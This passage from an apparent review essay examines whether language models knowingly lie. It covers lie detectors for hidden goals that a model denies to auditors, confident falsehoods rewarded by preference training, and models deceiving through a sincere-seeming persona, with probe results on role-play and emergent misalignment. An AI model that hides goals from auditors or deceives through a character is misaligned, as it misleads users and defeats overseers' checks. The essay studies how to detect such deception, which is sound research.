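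Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal that it knows about and will deny. Their detector catches 75% of such false denials and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If it flags the model's denial, the chance of a hidden goal rises from 20% to 65%. That is a good reason to investigate further, which is all the weak hope requires. If it doesn't flag the denial, the chance that the model has no such goal rises from 80% to about 94%, still short of 95%.

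The second figure also assumes that the detector catches 75% of well-hidden lies, which are the ones that tests leave out. If it catches only 25% of those, the absence of a flag raises the chance that the model is clean to 83%.

Builders of test models can often avoid the circularity when testing the weak hope. They need to show that a model pursues its hidden goal. The detector only has to help auditors find that goal, even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying. To test the strong hope, the builders must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says.

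Cooney and colleagues give arguments for pursuing each. Harmful behaviour is what ultimately matters, and a model could have a bad goal without being aware of it, so even an honest answer might not reveal the goal. But the most dangerous models may need to know their goals to pursue them consistently without getting caught. Evidence that a model believes it has a bad goal could then be more informative than a single harmful action, which might be a mistake. They conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods and that the weak one remains plausible. The higher scores that Hollinsworth and colleagues later reported don't settle the question, because their test also kept only lies that a reasoning judge could detect.

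### Indifference to truth

A tuned model might also say false things because its training did not reward it for saying true ones. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues this using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. Liars need a view about what is true to conceal it, while bullshitters want to make an impression and don't care whether what they say is true.

DeVilling concludes that an assertion is bullshit when the impression it makes on the audience, rather than the evidence for it, determines how it is presented. He argues that preference training produces such assertions because raters reward confident replies and mark down ones that admit uncertainty. In his example, a model without access to a clock states that it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo, then apologises when the user points out that it can't know. This requires no intention to deceive, because the training rewards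 the appearance of knowledge.

This explains confident guesses well, but DeVilling overstates the case in saying that truth has no effect on the reward. Raters can recognise some false statements and mark them down, and training on maths problems often rewards correct answers directly. Herrmann and Levinstein also reject the inference from what training rewards to how the model works. Evolution favours reproduction, yet people often track the truth because it helps them survive. A model that learned to satisfy users might likewise track the truth, if only to avoid errors they would notice.

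DeVilling assumes that models have no beliefs, so no measurement of belief could count against his version of the argument. A testable version would be that a model's beliefs have no effect on what it claims. Take the model that says "Auckland" while apparently believing that the capital is Wellington, and suppose researchers could change that belief to Auckland. If the model is trying to mislead the user about the capital, it should now name another city, but if it is indifferent to the truth, it should still say "Auckland".

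A model with a reason to promote Auckland would also give the same answer in both cases, much as a salesperson might call every vacuum cleaner quiet. If the salesperson knows that a particular machine is loud, most of the definitions above would count the claim as a lie, even though that belief doesn't explain why they made it. The rest of the conversation can help show whether the belief affects what they say. If they avoid the noise rating or deflect questions about it because they know the machine is loud, they are doing something we wouldn't expect from someone indifferent to the truth.

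The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues studied was not fully indifferent to the truth, because its claims still partly followed the facts after preference training. Changing a model's belief and checking whether its claim changes would test the belief's effect more directly than their Bullshit Index does.

### Speaking through a persona

When a model plays a character, a false statement may be sincere for that character, which raises a different doubt about whether the model knowingly misrepresents. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator (the language model with its sampling procedure and interface) from the characters it produces. According to the paper, it is inappropriate to attribute beliefs to the dialogue system, but a character can appear to have them if the portrayal is convincing enough.

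A system could conceivably deceive people by adopting a character who believes the falsehood. If only the character's beliefs are active while it speaks, a detector that looks for a contrary belief will find nothing. This scenario goes further than *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which holds that the simulator has no agency of its own and that there is therefore no deceiver behind the character.

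Experiments can partly test whether a character's beliefs replace the model's ordinary ones. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 historical personas and false statements those figures would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. They used a truth probe to score the statements on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. They also presented the claims as the model's own statements, then challenged the model or asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim.

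They compared two ways of training a persona with emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more broadly. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

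Training on answers written in character changed the model's answers much more than it changed the probe's score, and Sturgeon and colleagues report the same pattern for prompting. This suggests that the model often keeps its ordinary belief during role-play. The other two kinds of training seem to affect the belief itself more. The emergent misalignment figures come from different statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

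The evidence has other weaknesses. The false historical statements scored 0.43 after training on answers in character, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly respond to how plausible a statement sounds. von Klinski and colleagues object that the probed statements were in the user's message, so the model hadn't chosen to make them. Moving the statements to the model's own turn didn't significantly change the results, but the researchers had still written them. And a model that abandons a claim after hearing that many experts disagree may just be giving in to the user. Challenging true statements in the same way would show how often that happens.

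To distinguish a sincere character from a lying model, researchers would need to show that the model's ordinary belief remains active while the character speaks, and that changing this belief changes what the character says. To show that a system deceives through a sincere character, they would need to find out why it adopts that character. They could keep the instructions fixed and vary whether the truth would hinder the system's goal. If the character appears only when the truth would hinder the goal, something in the system may be selecting the character for that reason. A trained habit could produce the same pattern, so they would also need to vary what the listener already knows, as with the dog and its sceptical owner.
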